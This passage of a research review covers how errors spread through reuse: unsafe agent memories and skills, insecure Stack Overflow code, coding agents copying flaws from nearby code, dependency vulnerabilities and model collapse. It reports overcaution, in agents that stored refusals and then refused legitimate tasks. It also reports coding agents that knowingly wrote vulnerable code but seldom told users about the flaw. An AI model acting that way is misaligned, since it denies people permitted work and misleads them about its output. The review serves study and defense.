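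A reminder was less effective on the newer models, lowering the average from 66.4% to 53.2%. GPT-5.2's unsafe sales responses fell from ten out of ten to none, but all ten of its service responses remained unsafe. Two other models gave two more unsafe sales responses than before. A reminder about tool safety also had uneven results, reducing unsafe reuse from 56% to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro but raising it from 40% to 52% for Kimi K2.

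Storing refusals had a clearer drawback. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents that stored them completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they also began to refuse legitimate requests.

Letting an agent correct its memory may help more than safety instructions alone, at least when the agent is answering questions. By the third round with biased ratings, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers 83.1% of the time. Xie and colleagues reduced this to 53.7% with safety instructions, and to 26.9% when they added a tool for correcting memories. In tasks with several steps, however, the instructions and tool together only reduced unsafe behaviour from 90.4% to 81.7%.

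Mao and colleagues used the agent OpenClaw to compare several protections for saved skills. Their own system, SafeEvolve, has a model look for unsafe steps in each new skill and delete or narrow them. It also retires skills that later lead to harm. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts an edit only if the skill still works on a small set of ordinary tasks. The table shows the results from the new session, after earlier sessions that included harmful tasks.

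| Protection | Tasks with harmful behaviour | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper (safety skills and a separate monitor) | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw (audit with fixed rules) | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but its agents completed far fewer tasks. SecureClaw caused harm in only one more task out of 150 than SafeEvolve, and it completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. Even selecting skills only for usefulness prevented more than half of the harm, so some of the unsafe skills were probably not very useful.

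## Insecure code copied by programmers and by coding agents

Programmers were reusing flawed code long before agents began to save their own tools. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that opened in 2008, people post snippets of code that others paste into their own programs. The site works much like a shared memory store. A programmer searches for an entry about a similar problem and usually finds code that runs, but may not notice that an attacker could exploit it. Because the posts and many of the programs are public, researchers have traced flawed snippets on a scale that would be hard to match with agents' private notes.

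### Insecure snippets in Android apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) measured how often such snippets end up in Android apps. They took every post about Android on the site as of March 2016 and kept the snippets that use standard libraries for tasks such as encryption, secure connections and authentication. This left 3,834 distinct snippets, 1,360 of them from answers.

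Two reviewers labelled each answer snippet as secure or insecure, and a third helped settle disagreements. They called a snippet insecure only if the problem was obvious, such as an outdated encryption method or a key written into the code. They labelled a snippet secure if it fell short of best practice but was not easy to exploit, or if its safety depended on a setting the developer would choose. By these rules, 420 of the 1,360 snippets were insecure.

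Fischer and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, and applied it to the whole set. It labelled 1,161 snippets, or 30%, as insecure. In its best test, it classified about 90% of the snippets correctly but missed 19 of the 84 insecure ones.

Finding the snippets in apps was harder, because developers publish apps in compiled form. Fischer and colleagues converted the snippets and the apps to a common format and mapped how data flows between the instructions in each. They counted a match only if the two maps were at least 91% similar and the app also contained the snippet's fixed values and security function names. They searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play.

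Of these apps, 15.4% contained a security-related snippet from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those had at least one insecure snippet. But most of the matches come from a single snippet, which appeared in 180,388 apps. It switches off the check that an app is talking to the right server, so someone on the same network could impersonate that server. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of all the apps.

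The figures could be too high. The most common snippet consists mostly of empty functions. The usual comparison can't tell empty functions apart, so Fischer and colleagues identified the snippet by the names of its three functions. Those names come from a standard Java interface, so an app would match even if its developer wrote the same empty functions without seeing the post. A match also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the app.

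The figures could also be too low. The search covered only free apps and Android posts, and it missed copies that developers had changed substantially. The software also failed to process a third of the snippets from questions. The study is good evidence that insecure code on Stack Overflow appears in many apps, but weaker evidence that developers copied it from there in every case.

Warnings did not seem to reduce copying. Insecure snippets that commenters had flagged appeared in more apps than those without a warning, and the most common insecure snippet had been flagged. Popularity probably explains this, because a widely read post attracts both comments and copies. Insecure answers with a warning averaged about 16,500 views, and those without averaged 10,000.

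Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six studies of code on Stack Overflow using newer data. Four gave significantly different results, but Fischer and colleagues' finding about encryption code held up. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that flaws in encryption code last because it takes a specialist to find and fix them.

Other snippets do change. One piece of C code from January 2013 had three flaws that nobody corrected for almost six years. By July 2020, someone had fixed two of them. Anyone who copied the code before those fixes still has all three flaws unless they corrected their own copy.

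### Why copies outlive corrections

Suppose a second team copies the test script from the payment project, including the line that leaves out the refund test. An engineer on the first team later corrects the mistake in the original script. The second team's copy still has the mistake, and nobody on that team has any reason to look at it.

In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security* (2024), Jallow, Schilling and colleagues searched 11,479 popular GitHub projects for every version of 1.5 million Stack Overflow snippets that had been edited at least once. They found likely copies in 2,824 projects, 2,109 of which had at least one outdated version. They also searched each project's history for signs that a developer had updated a copy after the post changed, and found none.

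Most edits to snippets are unrelated to security. Jallow and colleagues checked the likely candidates by hand and found 26 posts where edits had fixed bugs or vulnerabilities that were still present in a total of 43 projects. In one case, the developers of Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine, added a flawed snippet in January 2012. Someone corrected the post in March 2021, after a commenter pointed out that attackers could use the flaw to read confidential data. The project still contained the old version when Jallow and colleagues searched it.

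The order of events is known in 29 cases. In 17 of them, a developer copied the snippet before anyone had raised the problem, so even a careful check of the post that day would have found no warning. The first warning came almost three years later on average. In the other 12, the warning had been there for more than a year on average when the developer copied the snippet.

Recording where the code came from did not solve the problem either. Thirteen of the 43 projects credited Stack Overflow in their code but still missed the fix. Their developers could have used the credit to find it, but someone would have had to go back and check. When Jallow and colleagues contacted the 43 projects, the maintainers of 33 fixed the problem, so most were willing to act once they knew.

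The same thing happens with whole files. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus studied this in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (2022). An orphan vulnerability is a flaw that survives in copied code after the original project has fixed it. They searched World of Code, a collection of nearly all publicly available source code, for exact copies of files with known flaws. The table shows three of their four cases, with the number of projects in each group.

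| Flaw and year of the original fix | Still has a vulnerable version | Has a fixed version | Changed the file, result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| libpng, an image library (2017) | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |
| Heartbleed, in the encryption library OpenSSL (2014) | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| A later flaw in OpenSSL (2021) | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |

These counts overstate the danger. Many of the projects are forks, which are copies of an entire project that developers often make for one small change and then abandon. When Reid and colleagues merged related projects, the 1,614 cases in the last row fell to 132. For libpng, they also treated every version before the fix as potentially vulnerable. After they removed forks, duplicates and projects with no recent activity, 1,457 projects remained.

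Heartbleed shows that copies of a flaw can get fixed. Of the 121 projects that still had it, 113 had been inactive since before the original fix. This may be because Heartbleed was one of the most widely publicised flaws in the history of the internet, but it had also been in OpenSSL for only about two years, which left less time for copying.

Maintainers of ordinary projects were harder to reach. Reid and colleagues sent a patch for the libpng flaw to 82 projects that still had it. Seven accepted the patch, one updated the library instead, and two chose to keep the vulnerable code. The others did not reply within two weeks. Jallow and colleagues had much more success, perhaps because they had chosen popular, well-maintained projects.

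Automatic warnings missed these copies too. GitHub's Dependabot alerts developers to known flaws in the outside libraries that their project lists as dependencies. It can't check a library whose files a developer has pasted into the project, because that copy isn't on the list. Dependabot flagged none of the vulnerable libpng copies on GitHub that Reid and colleagues examined, although it had found other problems in several of the same projects. A listed library can also pass on flaws, but its listing links the project back to the source.

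In a larger study, Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) started from 3,615 known vulnerabilities and found more than 3 million copied files containing them in more than 700,000 projects. These counts exclude most forks, so abandoned forks cannot explain the scale of the copying.

### One flaw over fifteen years

The studies discussed so far counted copies at one time or compared versions of the same code. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) traces one mistake from its earliest known appearance into forums, courses, working software and chatbots. The mistake is in a few lines of JavaScript that turn a computer into a simple web server. The code doesn't check that a requested file is inside the folder meant for visitors, so an attacker can read other files on the machine.

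The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found dates from 2010, on GitHub's service for sharing code snippets. One commenter pointed out the flaw in 2012 and another in 2014, but then someone tested the code and declared it safe. The argument recurred in 2018, when another developer insisted that the person warning about the flaw had misunderstood.

By 2015 the code was in a document that volunteers had written for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The flawed version reached Stack Overflow late that year, on a page that has since had more than 758,000 views, and no one fixed the Mozilla document until 2022. The same pattern appeared under another question in 2016, where one developer suspected a problem but could not demonstrate it, so readers went on treating the code as safe. Several programming courses also taught it.

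The tests probably misled people because a browser tidies up a web address before sending it, which removes the part that would trigger the flaw. Developers who tested the server with a browser therefore saw it behave correctly, but an attacker can use software that sends the address unchanged. Such a test is worse than no test, because it gave people defending the code apparent evidence that it was safe. An agent that ran the same test and saved "file server checked, safe" would pass that false assurance to every later session that read the note.

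To count the copies in working software, Akhoundali and colleagues built an automatic pipeline:

1. They searched GitHub for files containing terms typical of the pattern and found 41,870 files in 40,546 projects.
2. A program that analyses code without running it flagged 8,397 of them as possibly vulnerable.
3. They tried to start each flagged program in an isolated environment. This failed for 3,908 programs and left 4,489.
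4. They attacked each running program to see whether they could read a test file outside the permitted folder. They succeeded in 1,756 cases.
5. GPT-4 wrote a patch for each vulnerable program. The pipeline then checked that the program still ran and that the attack no longer worked, which gave 1,600 usable patches.

A real attack succeeded in each of the 1,756 cases, so false alarms are not a concern, but the pipeline missed many vulnerable projects. Of the 30 most popular projects that failed to start automatically, nine proved vulnerable when the researchers started them by hand. The count doesn't show how many of the servers were open to the public, and some maintainers replied that they used the code only for development or testing.

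Akhoundali and colleagues sent full details of the flaw to 464 projects, and 63 of them (14%) fixed it. They wrote privately to 31 popular projects, of which 13 (42%) fixed the flaw, compared with 50 (12%) of the 433 projects that received a public patch. Some maintainers mistook the reports for spam. One fix was to material for a web development course at a leading American university, and it may have prevented more copies of the flaw than a fix to an ordinary project would have.

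Nobody can say exactly how many of the 1,756 programs descend from the 2010 snippet. Some developers may have made the same mistake independently, since joining a folder name to a file name is an obvious way to write such a server. The number of flawed projects rose until 2017, soon after the code spread to popular sites, and again from 2019, when a popular free course came out. Akhoundali and colleagues suggest the course caused the second rise but say this needs more evidence.

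### Chatbots that reproduce the flaw

Language models learn from public code, so a widely copied mistake can also reach people who never saw the original post. Akhoundali and colleagues asked several chatbots to write a file server without outside libraries. They repeated each request ten times per chatbot, then tried to attack the resulting programs.

| Request | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 (95%) |
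| Make the previous program secure | 42 of 80 (53%) |
| Write a secure file server | 56 of 80 (70%) |

Overall, asking for a correction after the code was written worked better than asking for security at the start. The exception was the "creative" setting of Microsoft's Copilot, which did better when the first request asked for security. GPT-3.5 and another Copilot setting never produced a secure program, whatever the request.

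These chatbots are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The test also can't show that the chatbots learned the flaw from the snippet's descendants, because a model could make this mistake for the same reasons a person does. Akhoundali and colleagues also point out that forum readers could at least see that people disagreed about whether the code was safe, whereas a chatbot presents the code without the argument. Programmers who publish such code also add to the material future models may train on.

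### Coding agents and the code around them

A coding agent reads a project's existing code before it writes anything new, so it could reproduce a flaw it never learned in training. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents carry flaws from existing code into their own work. They gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of similar code nearby, so any consistent difference in the results must come from that code.

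The first experiment had 96 tasks, made from 24 small web services in four programming frameworks. The agent had to write a new service in a project that already contained up to five others, which it didn't need and the instructions didn't mention. Sun and colleagues made a secure and an insecure version of each existing service, and also ran every task with none present. They then tested whether the agent's service worked and whether standard attacks succeeded against it.

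Insecure neighbours lowered the share of services that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours had a slightly larger effect in this setting, raising the share by an average of 4.4 points, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The second experiment used five real projects in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. In these languages, a missing check can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places where programmers had once made such a mistake, removed the code there, and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure and one where it was less secure. The researchers then built the program and ran an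 input known to trigger the original flaw.

All five agents did much worse with the insecure version. The share of programs that built and resisted the input was 35.4 percentage points lower on average, with a range of 25 to 49 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, succeeding in 91% of runs with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code. In one published example, it read a similar function elsewhere in the project and included a safety check only when that function had one.

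The 3.4-point average is the difference between having insecure neighbours and having none, whereas the 35.4-point average is the difference between having insecure code and having secure code nearby. Measured the second way, the web services figure is 7.8 points, still far below 35.4. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agents relied more on existing code in the C and C++ tasks because they had to understand it to do the work. Those tasks had no version without similar code, so nobody can tell how much of the 35.4 points is harm from insecure examples and how much is help from secure ones.

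The size of the gap also depends on how Sun and colleagues chose the tasks. They began with 1,507 known flaws, kept those with similar code elsewhere in the project, and reviewed about 50 by hand to find 20 that suited the test. An agent working on an ordinary task may find no close match. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it was the same for every agent in both experiments.

The agents copied selectively. When the neighbouring services had flaws that could not occur in the new one, the results changed little and in no consistent direction. Five relevant neighbours had more influence than one, both good and bad. This resembles the experience-following that Xiong and colleagues found with stored examples. Here the code base serves as the memory store, and the agent does its own retrieval.

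### Instructions and recognition

Developers often ask an agent to follow a project's existing style. Sun and colleagues found that this instruction made the agents copy more of the existing code, whether it was good or bad. In the web services test, the instruction doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code for GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. The table shows how instructions changed the gap between secure and insecure code in the C and C++ projects.

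| Instruction | Range of gaps across the five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Take care not to copy bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

A warning not to copy bugs narrowed the gap for every agent in these projects. On the web services, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached with no neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with the instruction to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting better at telling secure code from insecure code.

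A general reminder about security improved the agents' work even when there was no code to copy, but bad examples could still influence them. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every run with secure code nearby and in only 68% of runs with insecure code nearby.

Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents about the vulnerable code they had written. In one copy of the conversation, they asked whether the code contained bugs, and the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. In another copy, they asked why the agents had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases the agents said they had followed other code in the project, which had a similar flaw.

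A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not always accurate, but here it is consistent with the controlled comparison. The recognition rate is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues asked only about vulnerable code, so an agent that reported bugs in everything would also score well. Still, the agents often knew enough to find the flaw but did not apply that knowledge while writing the code.

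They also seldom told the user about the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

### Could the copied flaws multiply?

Once a developer accepts vulnerable code into a project, later agents can copy it too. Sun and colleagues warn that this cycle could steadily make code bases less secure, but their experiments cover only one step of it.

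A rough calculation shows what the cycle would require. Let *x* be the share of similar code in a project that is flawed, and suppose an agent's chance of writing flawed code rises in a straight line with *x*. If that chance is *a* when all the similar code is secure and *b* when all of it is insecure, then

chance of new flawed code = *a* + (*b* − *a*)*x*

New code makes the project worse on average as long as this chance is greater than *x*. The two are equal when

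*x* = *a* / (1 − *b* + *a*)

For GPT-5.6 Sol without special instructions, *a* is 0.09 and *b* is 0.58, so the flawed share of the code would settle at about 18%, twice the failure rate in fully secure surroundings. With the security reminder, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.32. New code would then be less likely to be flawed than the code around it, and the flawed share would shrink towards zero as the project grew.

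These figures are illustrative. The experiments did not test a mix of secure and insecure surrounding code in the C and C++ projects, the 20 tasks were unusually suited to copying, and a few of the failures may have been programs that didn't build. The calculation also treats every flawed example as equally influential, but one in a file that agents read often could do more damage. Still, it shows that copying can raise the number of flaws without making it grow indefinitely, and that a moderate drop in copying could make a large difference over time.

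Old flaws can remain in a project even as the share of flawed code falls. If a project whose 10 functions are all flawed gains 90 secure ones, only 10% of its functions are flawed, but an attacker can still exploit any of the original 10.

### What carries over from people to agents

People and agents both tend to reuse code that works and resembles what they need, but testing whether code works often doesn't show whether it is secure. Copying can also spread good practice. Fischer and colleagues found secure snippets for hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, in 4,012 apps and insecure ones in only 14. A project's best examples may therefore deserve as much attention as its worst.

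As with code copied by programmers, fixing a function that an agent used as a model does not fix the functions already based on it, though later agents will find a better example. Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix known vulnerabilities before giving an agent new work, which avoids having to find the copies later.

Copies of insecure code could be harder to find when agents make them than when people do. Reid and colleagues looked for identical files, and Jallow and colleagues for identical or very similar passages. An agent can leave out the same safety check in new code with different names and structure, so a search for matching text might miss it. Attacking the running program, as Akhoundali and colleagues did, would still reveal the flaw, but someone has to design an attack for each kind of mistake.

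Unlike the programmers who argued about the file server for years, agents can often identify the flaw as soon as someone asks, so a review after each task might catch many copied mistakes before they enter the project. Sun and colleagues recommend such a review but did not test whether agents would then fix the code correctly, or how often they would wrongly flag secure code.

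## Vulnerabilities inherited through software dependencies

If a developer pastes flawed code into a project, the flaw stays unless someone edits the copy. The developer can instead refer to outside code by name and version, and a package manager, such as Maven for Java or npm for JavaScript, downloads it when someone builds or installs the program. If the package's maintainers fix a flaw, the program can receive the fix without anyone rewriting its code.

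Developers call such a package a dependency. It is direct if the program names it, and transitive if it is included because another dependency needs it. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) cites an estimate that the average Java application relies on 40 outside libraries. A vulnerability in any of them becomes part of the application, even though the application's developers didn't write the flawed code and may never have heard of the library.

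### How a fix moves along a chain

Suppose the online shop's payment program uses an invoice package, which uses a PDF package, which uses an image package with a vulnerability. The image package's maintainers publish a fix 10 days after someone reports the problem. The PDF package's maintainers take another 30 days to release a version that uses the fix, the invoice package's maintainers take 60 days after that, and the shop takes 20. If *d*₀ is the time to produce the fix and *d*₁ to *d*₃ are the delays at the three links, the total is

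*T* = *d*₀ + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ = 10 + 30 + 60 + 20 = 120 days

The shop's own developers account for only 20 of those days.

A pinned version can block the fix completely. If the PDF package requires version 1.4 of the image package and nobody changes that line, every new release of the invoice package and the payment program will include the flaw. If the PDF package instead allows version 1.4 or later, the shop can get the fix the next time it builds its program, even if the maintainers in between do nothing. But it will also get any new bugs in later versions.

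A new release doesn't always include the fix. *Vulnerability Propagation in Package Managers Used in iOS Development* (Rahkema and Pfahl, 2023) gives an example with a chain of three libraries. The middle library adopts the fix, but the last library then publishes a release that still depends on the old version of the middle one, and removes the flaw only in the release after that.

The shop could also override the PDF package's choice and directly require the fixed image package. In Maven, an override in one program doesn't carry over to other programs that depend on it. Choosing a safe version also takes knowledge. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) examined 295,951 project files that overrode the version of a library with known vulnerabilities. About 87% avoided at least one vulnerability, but only 14% avoided all of them.

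### How common inherited flaws are

Several studies from 2025 measured inherited vulnerabilities in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about 4.1 million published package versions. Only 1% had a known vulnerability in their own code, but another 46.8% inherited one from their dependencies.

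The number of affected releases grows quickly with distance from the vulnerable package. Packages with their own vulnerabilities had an average of 17,993 dependent releases one step away and 142,948 two steps away. A few very popular packages probably account for much of this, since about a fifth of the vulnerable packages had no direct dependents. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration, with the median vulnerability in its data reaching nine projects and the most widespread reaching 4,386.

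Inherited vulnerabilities are common even when old releases are excluded. *Decoding Dependency Risks* (Nachuma, Hossan and colleagues, 2025) examined only the latest release of each package and found that 31.39% inherited a vulnerability from a direct dependency. Counting dependencies up to three levels deep raised the share to 62.89%.

Earlier estimates of the share of libraries affected by vulnerable dependencies varied widely. Rahkema and Pfahl cite a comparison by Düsing and Hermann that found 29% in Maven and 8% in npm, and work by Zerouali and colleagues that put the npm figure at 42.1%. The gap between the two npm figures suggests that the result depends heavily on which packages, versions and vulnerabilities researchers include.

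### How long fixes take to arrive

*Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how long vulnerabilities lasted at different dependency depths in Maven. Level 0 is the package that contains the flaw, and level 1 is a package that uses it directly.

| Level | Mean time to fix (days) | Median time to fix (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 215 | 65 |
| 1 | 429 | 140 |
| 3 | 792 | 355 |
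| 5 | 1,145 | 676 |
| 10 | 2,075 | 1,822 |

Each extra level added about six months on average. The trend is more reliable than the exact totals, because Przymus and colleagues say in one place that they count from when the vulnerability appeared and in another that they count from when someone published it.

They also measured the gap between each package's last affected release and its next clean one, which averaged 146 days at level 0 and 59 days at level 10. The averages for all 11 levels add up to about 915 days, less than half of the 2,075-day total. The gap probably misses much of the delay because it begins only at the last affected release, and a package can have several more affected releases before it adopts a fix.

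Most of the delay in removing an inherited vulnerability comes after a fix exists. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, found that maintainers had fixed 81.6% of vulnerabilities before announcing them publicly. About a third of direct dependents adopted the fix before the announcement. Most of the others could have done so but adopted it afterwards, with a median delay of 151 days. When the announcement came before the fix, the median delay was 249 days.

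The npm package registry had shown a similar gap between the release of fixes and their adoption. *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues, 2023) studied 458 vulnerabilities using data up to January 2020. Maintainers released a fix an average of 1.17 days after disclosure, but dependent packages took an average of 192.5 days to adopt it. Both medians were zero, so a typical package got the fix the same day, while a large minority waited much longer. More than a third of dependent packages had not adopted the fix when the data ended.

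Mir and colleagues cite earlier work by Alfadel and colleagues on PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, in which vulnerabilities went undiscovered for about three years. Maintainers fixed half of them only after the public announcement. Other packages may rely on the flawed code for years before anyone looks for a fix.

### The Log4j flaw

In December 2021, researchers disclosed a vulnerability in Log4j, a popular Java library that programs use to log their activity, that let attackers run their own code on other machines. A week later, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages in Maven Central, a public collection of Java packages, with at least one version that depended on the affected code. These made up more than 8% of the collection. The average vulnerability in Maven Central affected 2% of packages, and the median affected less than 0.1%.

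Google later corrected the count to just over 17,000 packages, or about 4%. The original announcement had listed two parts of Log4j as vulnerable, but only one of them was.

In Google's first, larger count, only about 7,000 of the 35,863 packages used Log4j directly. For more than 80%, the flaw was more than one level down in the chain of dependencies, most often five levels and sometimes as many as nine. Those packages generally had to wait for others to update first. Maintainers had fixed 4,620 packages in less than a week, which Google considered a huge effort, but Google still expected a full repair to take years. For earlier critical vulnerabilities in Maven, fixes had reached only 48% of affected packages.

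Repair was slow, as Google had predicted. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* tracked packages whose latest release still used a vulnerable version of Log4j. The affected share fell to 65% in three months but took 308 days to reach 50%. After 15 months, developers were still publishing new releases with the flaw, and 94% of these inherited it indirectly. Of 973 popular GitHub projects that used the vulnerable part of Log4j, 392 still had a vulnerable version.

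Pinning explains much of this. About 99% of dependency declarations in Maven name a single version, whereas npm developers often accept a range. The same work also covers where fixes were blocked for Maven vulnerabilities in general. Packages that depend directly on the vulnerable one blocked the fix on 35% of the affected paths, and all the intermediate packages further along blocked it on 37%.

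The researchers then simulated what would have happened to Log4j if packages had accepted a range of compatible versions. Changing only the direct dependents reduced the number of vulnerable releases by 46%, and changing packages down to the tenth level reduced it by 90%. The result assumes that developers would have accepted the proposed ranges as soon as the flaw became public.

### Does a vulnerable dependency make a program vulnerable?

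A program can depend on a flawed package without running the flawed part. If the shop uses the PDF package only for text, it may never call the function that opens images. Someone who counts only packages would still class the shop as exposed.

Mir and colleagues measured this overcount for about 3 million releases published between September 2021 and September 2022. For each vulnerability, they identified the functions that the fix changed. They built a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, covering each release and all its dependencies. They counted a release as affected only if the graph had a path from the release's own code to one of the changed functions.

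| What counts as exposure | Affected releases |
|---|---|
| A vulnerable package at any depth | about 1.1 million |
| A vulnerable direct dependency | 369,000 |
| A path to flawed code at any depth | about 14,000 |
| A path to flawed code in a direct dependency | about 7,600 |

Only about 1.2% of the releases with a vulnerable package in their dependency chain could reach the flawed code. Counting only those releases also changed the ranking of vulnerabilities. A flaw in the networking library Netty appeared in the chains of 142,177 releases, but only 90 could reach it. A flaw in dom4j, a library for reading structured documents, appeared in the chains of 47,820 releases, and 1,438 could reach it.

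Depth also mattered less by this measure. Direct dependencies accounted for more than half of the releases that could reach flawed code, and the first three levels of dependencies accounted for 94%. Fixes take longer to arrive through long chains, but the program is also less likely to use the flawed function.

The size of the overcount is uncertain. In *Understanding the Threats of Upstream Vulnerabilities to Downstream Projects*, Wu, Yu and colleagues also traced calls in Maven and found that, on average across libraries, a vulnerable library affected 10.4% of its dependent projects. Because of that averaging, the figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.2%. They also found that an attacker can't always use a path to the flaw. In 27.3% of the paths, the program had to meet more than ten conditions before it reached the flawed function.

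Package counts can also miss exposure because some vulnerable libraries are bundled inside a package's own files and, like the pasted libpng files, don't appear on the list of declared dependencies. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) searched the 100,000 most popular Python packages for such libraries and found 39 packages whose Python code could reach the flawed function.

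### Tools for tracking and updating dependencies

A lock file records the exact version of every package in an installation, including the dependencies of other dependencies. Developers can use it to repeat the installation later and see what has changed. It doesn't show whether any of those versions is safe, and it can keep an old version in place until someone updates the file.

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program so its owner can check whether a newly discovered flaw might affect it. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) tested several tools that produce or scan such lists. The tools could identify a vulnerable version of Log4j, but determining whether the program could reach the flawed function required separate analysis of the code.

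Advisory databases link each known vulnerability to the versions that contain it, and automatic scanners use them to warn developers. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 67% of developers knew about vulnerabilities in their dependencies. But published warnings seldom seem to be the direct reason for an update. Hasan and colleagues read 171 update requests and related discussions from projects that had adopted a fix, and only 7% mentioned the vulnerability. Most projects received the fix through routine maintenance.

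Automatic update requests make that maintenance easier. GitHub's Dependabot can propose a change whenever a new version of a dependency comes out, or only when an advisory reports a vulnerability. Hasan and colleagues compared 1,677 cases in which a project eventually adopted a fix.

| Dependabot use when the project adopted the fix | Cases | Median delay after the fixed release |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of use | 993 | 110.6 days |
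| Security updates only | 542 | 73.2 days |
| Updates for every new version | 142 | 10.4 days |

Routine updates can start earlier because they don't depend on an advisory. But teams that turn them on may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Even with routine updates, 31% of projects took more than 90 days, because a developer still has to accept the change. The delays are known for only 1,677 of the 44,450 links between vulnerabilities and projects.

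Developers have reasons to hesitate before updating dependencies. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (Mens and Decan, 2024) reviews evidence that Dependabot keeps projects more up to date but sends too many notifications and proposes too many incompatible updates. It also cites separate studies of npm and Maven in which nearly 12% of dependency upgrades introduced changes that could break the program using them.

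### Could a memory store use similar tools?

Each of these tools may have a counterpart in agent memory. This is an argument by analogy, because the software studies did not test agents.

| Software tool | Possible counterpart in a memory store |
|---|---|
| Lock file | A record of the exact entries in the agent's input during a task |
| Bill of materials | A list of the records and lessons behind each lesson or script |
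| Advisory database | A shared notice that an entry is wrong, with the correction |
| Automatic update request | A proposed change to every entry based on the one that was wrong |

In the payment case, an engineer who discovers the timing bug could publish a notice about the refund note. The system would then use the lists of sources to find the summary and the test script based on it, and propose a correction to each. The Maven evidence suggests that it should propose these corrections at once, starting with the entries closest to the original mistake. Otherwise each later summary would have to wait for the one before it to be corrected.

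The analogy is weakest where software relies on precise identification. Version 1.4 of a package contains the same code wherever someone installs it, so an advisory can specify exactly which programs have the flaw. A stored lesson usually has no version number, and another agent may have saved the same advice in different words.

Memory systems also seldom record what a lesson depends on. Developers have to keep a program's list of required packages reasonably complete because the program usually won't build if one is missing, whereas a lesson works just as well without a list of its sources. Wang and colleagues did record which lessons were in the input for each task, and a full dependency graph for memories would extend such records to everything derived from those memories.

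Even with that graph, a correction would not spread automatically. When a model merges an old lesson into a new one, it rewrites the content instead of referring to it, so the new lesson is more like pasted code than a dependency.

A list of the lessons in an agent's input could overstate exposure, as package counts do, because the agent may have ignored some of them. A call graph can help show whether a program calls the vulnerable code in a package, but a language model has no equivalent record of which sentences influenced its answer.

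## What model collapse shows about errors across generations

A model trained on an earlier model's output learns only an approximation of what the earlier model learned. Over many generations, small inaccuracies can add up and cause model collapse. The mathematics describes training, but its results depend on whether developers replace old material or keep it, a choice that developers of agent memory also face.

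### The training loop

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which developers train a model on real data, then train the next model on that model's output. At first, the models lose rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

The drift has three sources. The main one is that every data set is finite, so a rare case can be missing by chance. The model may also be too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Finally, training can miss the model's best fit, even with unlimited data.

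Chance alone can permanently remove a rare case from the training data. Suppose 1% of a shop's payments are refunds, and each generation trains on 200 payments that the previous model generated. At that rate, the chance that a data set contains no refunds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A model that only reproduces the proportions in its data would then never generate a refund, so no later model could learn about refunds either.

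### Repeatedly fitting a bell curve

The simplest example with numbers uses a normal distribution, the bell curve. Someone estimates its mean and variance from *M* samples, draws *M* new samples from the estimated curve, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. It is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. After *t* rounds,

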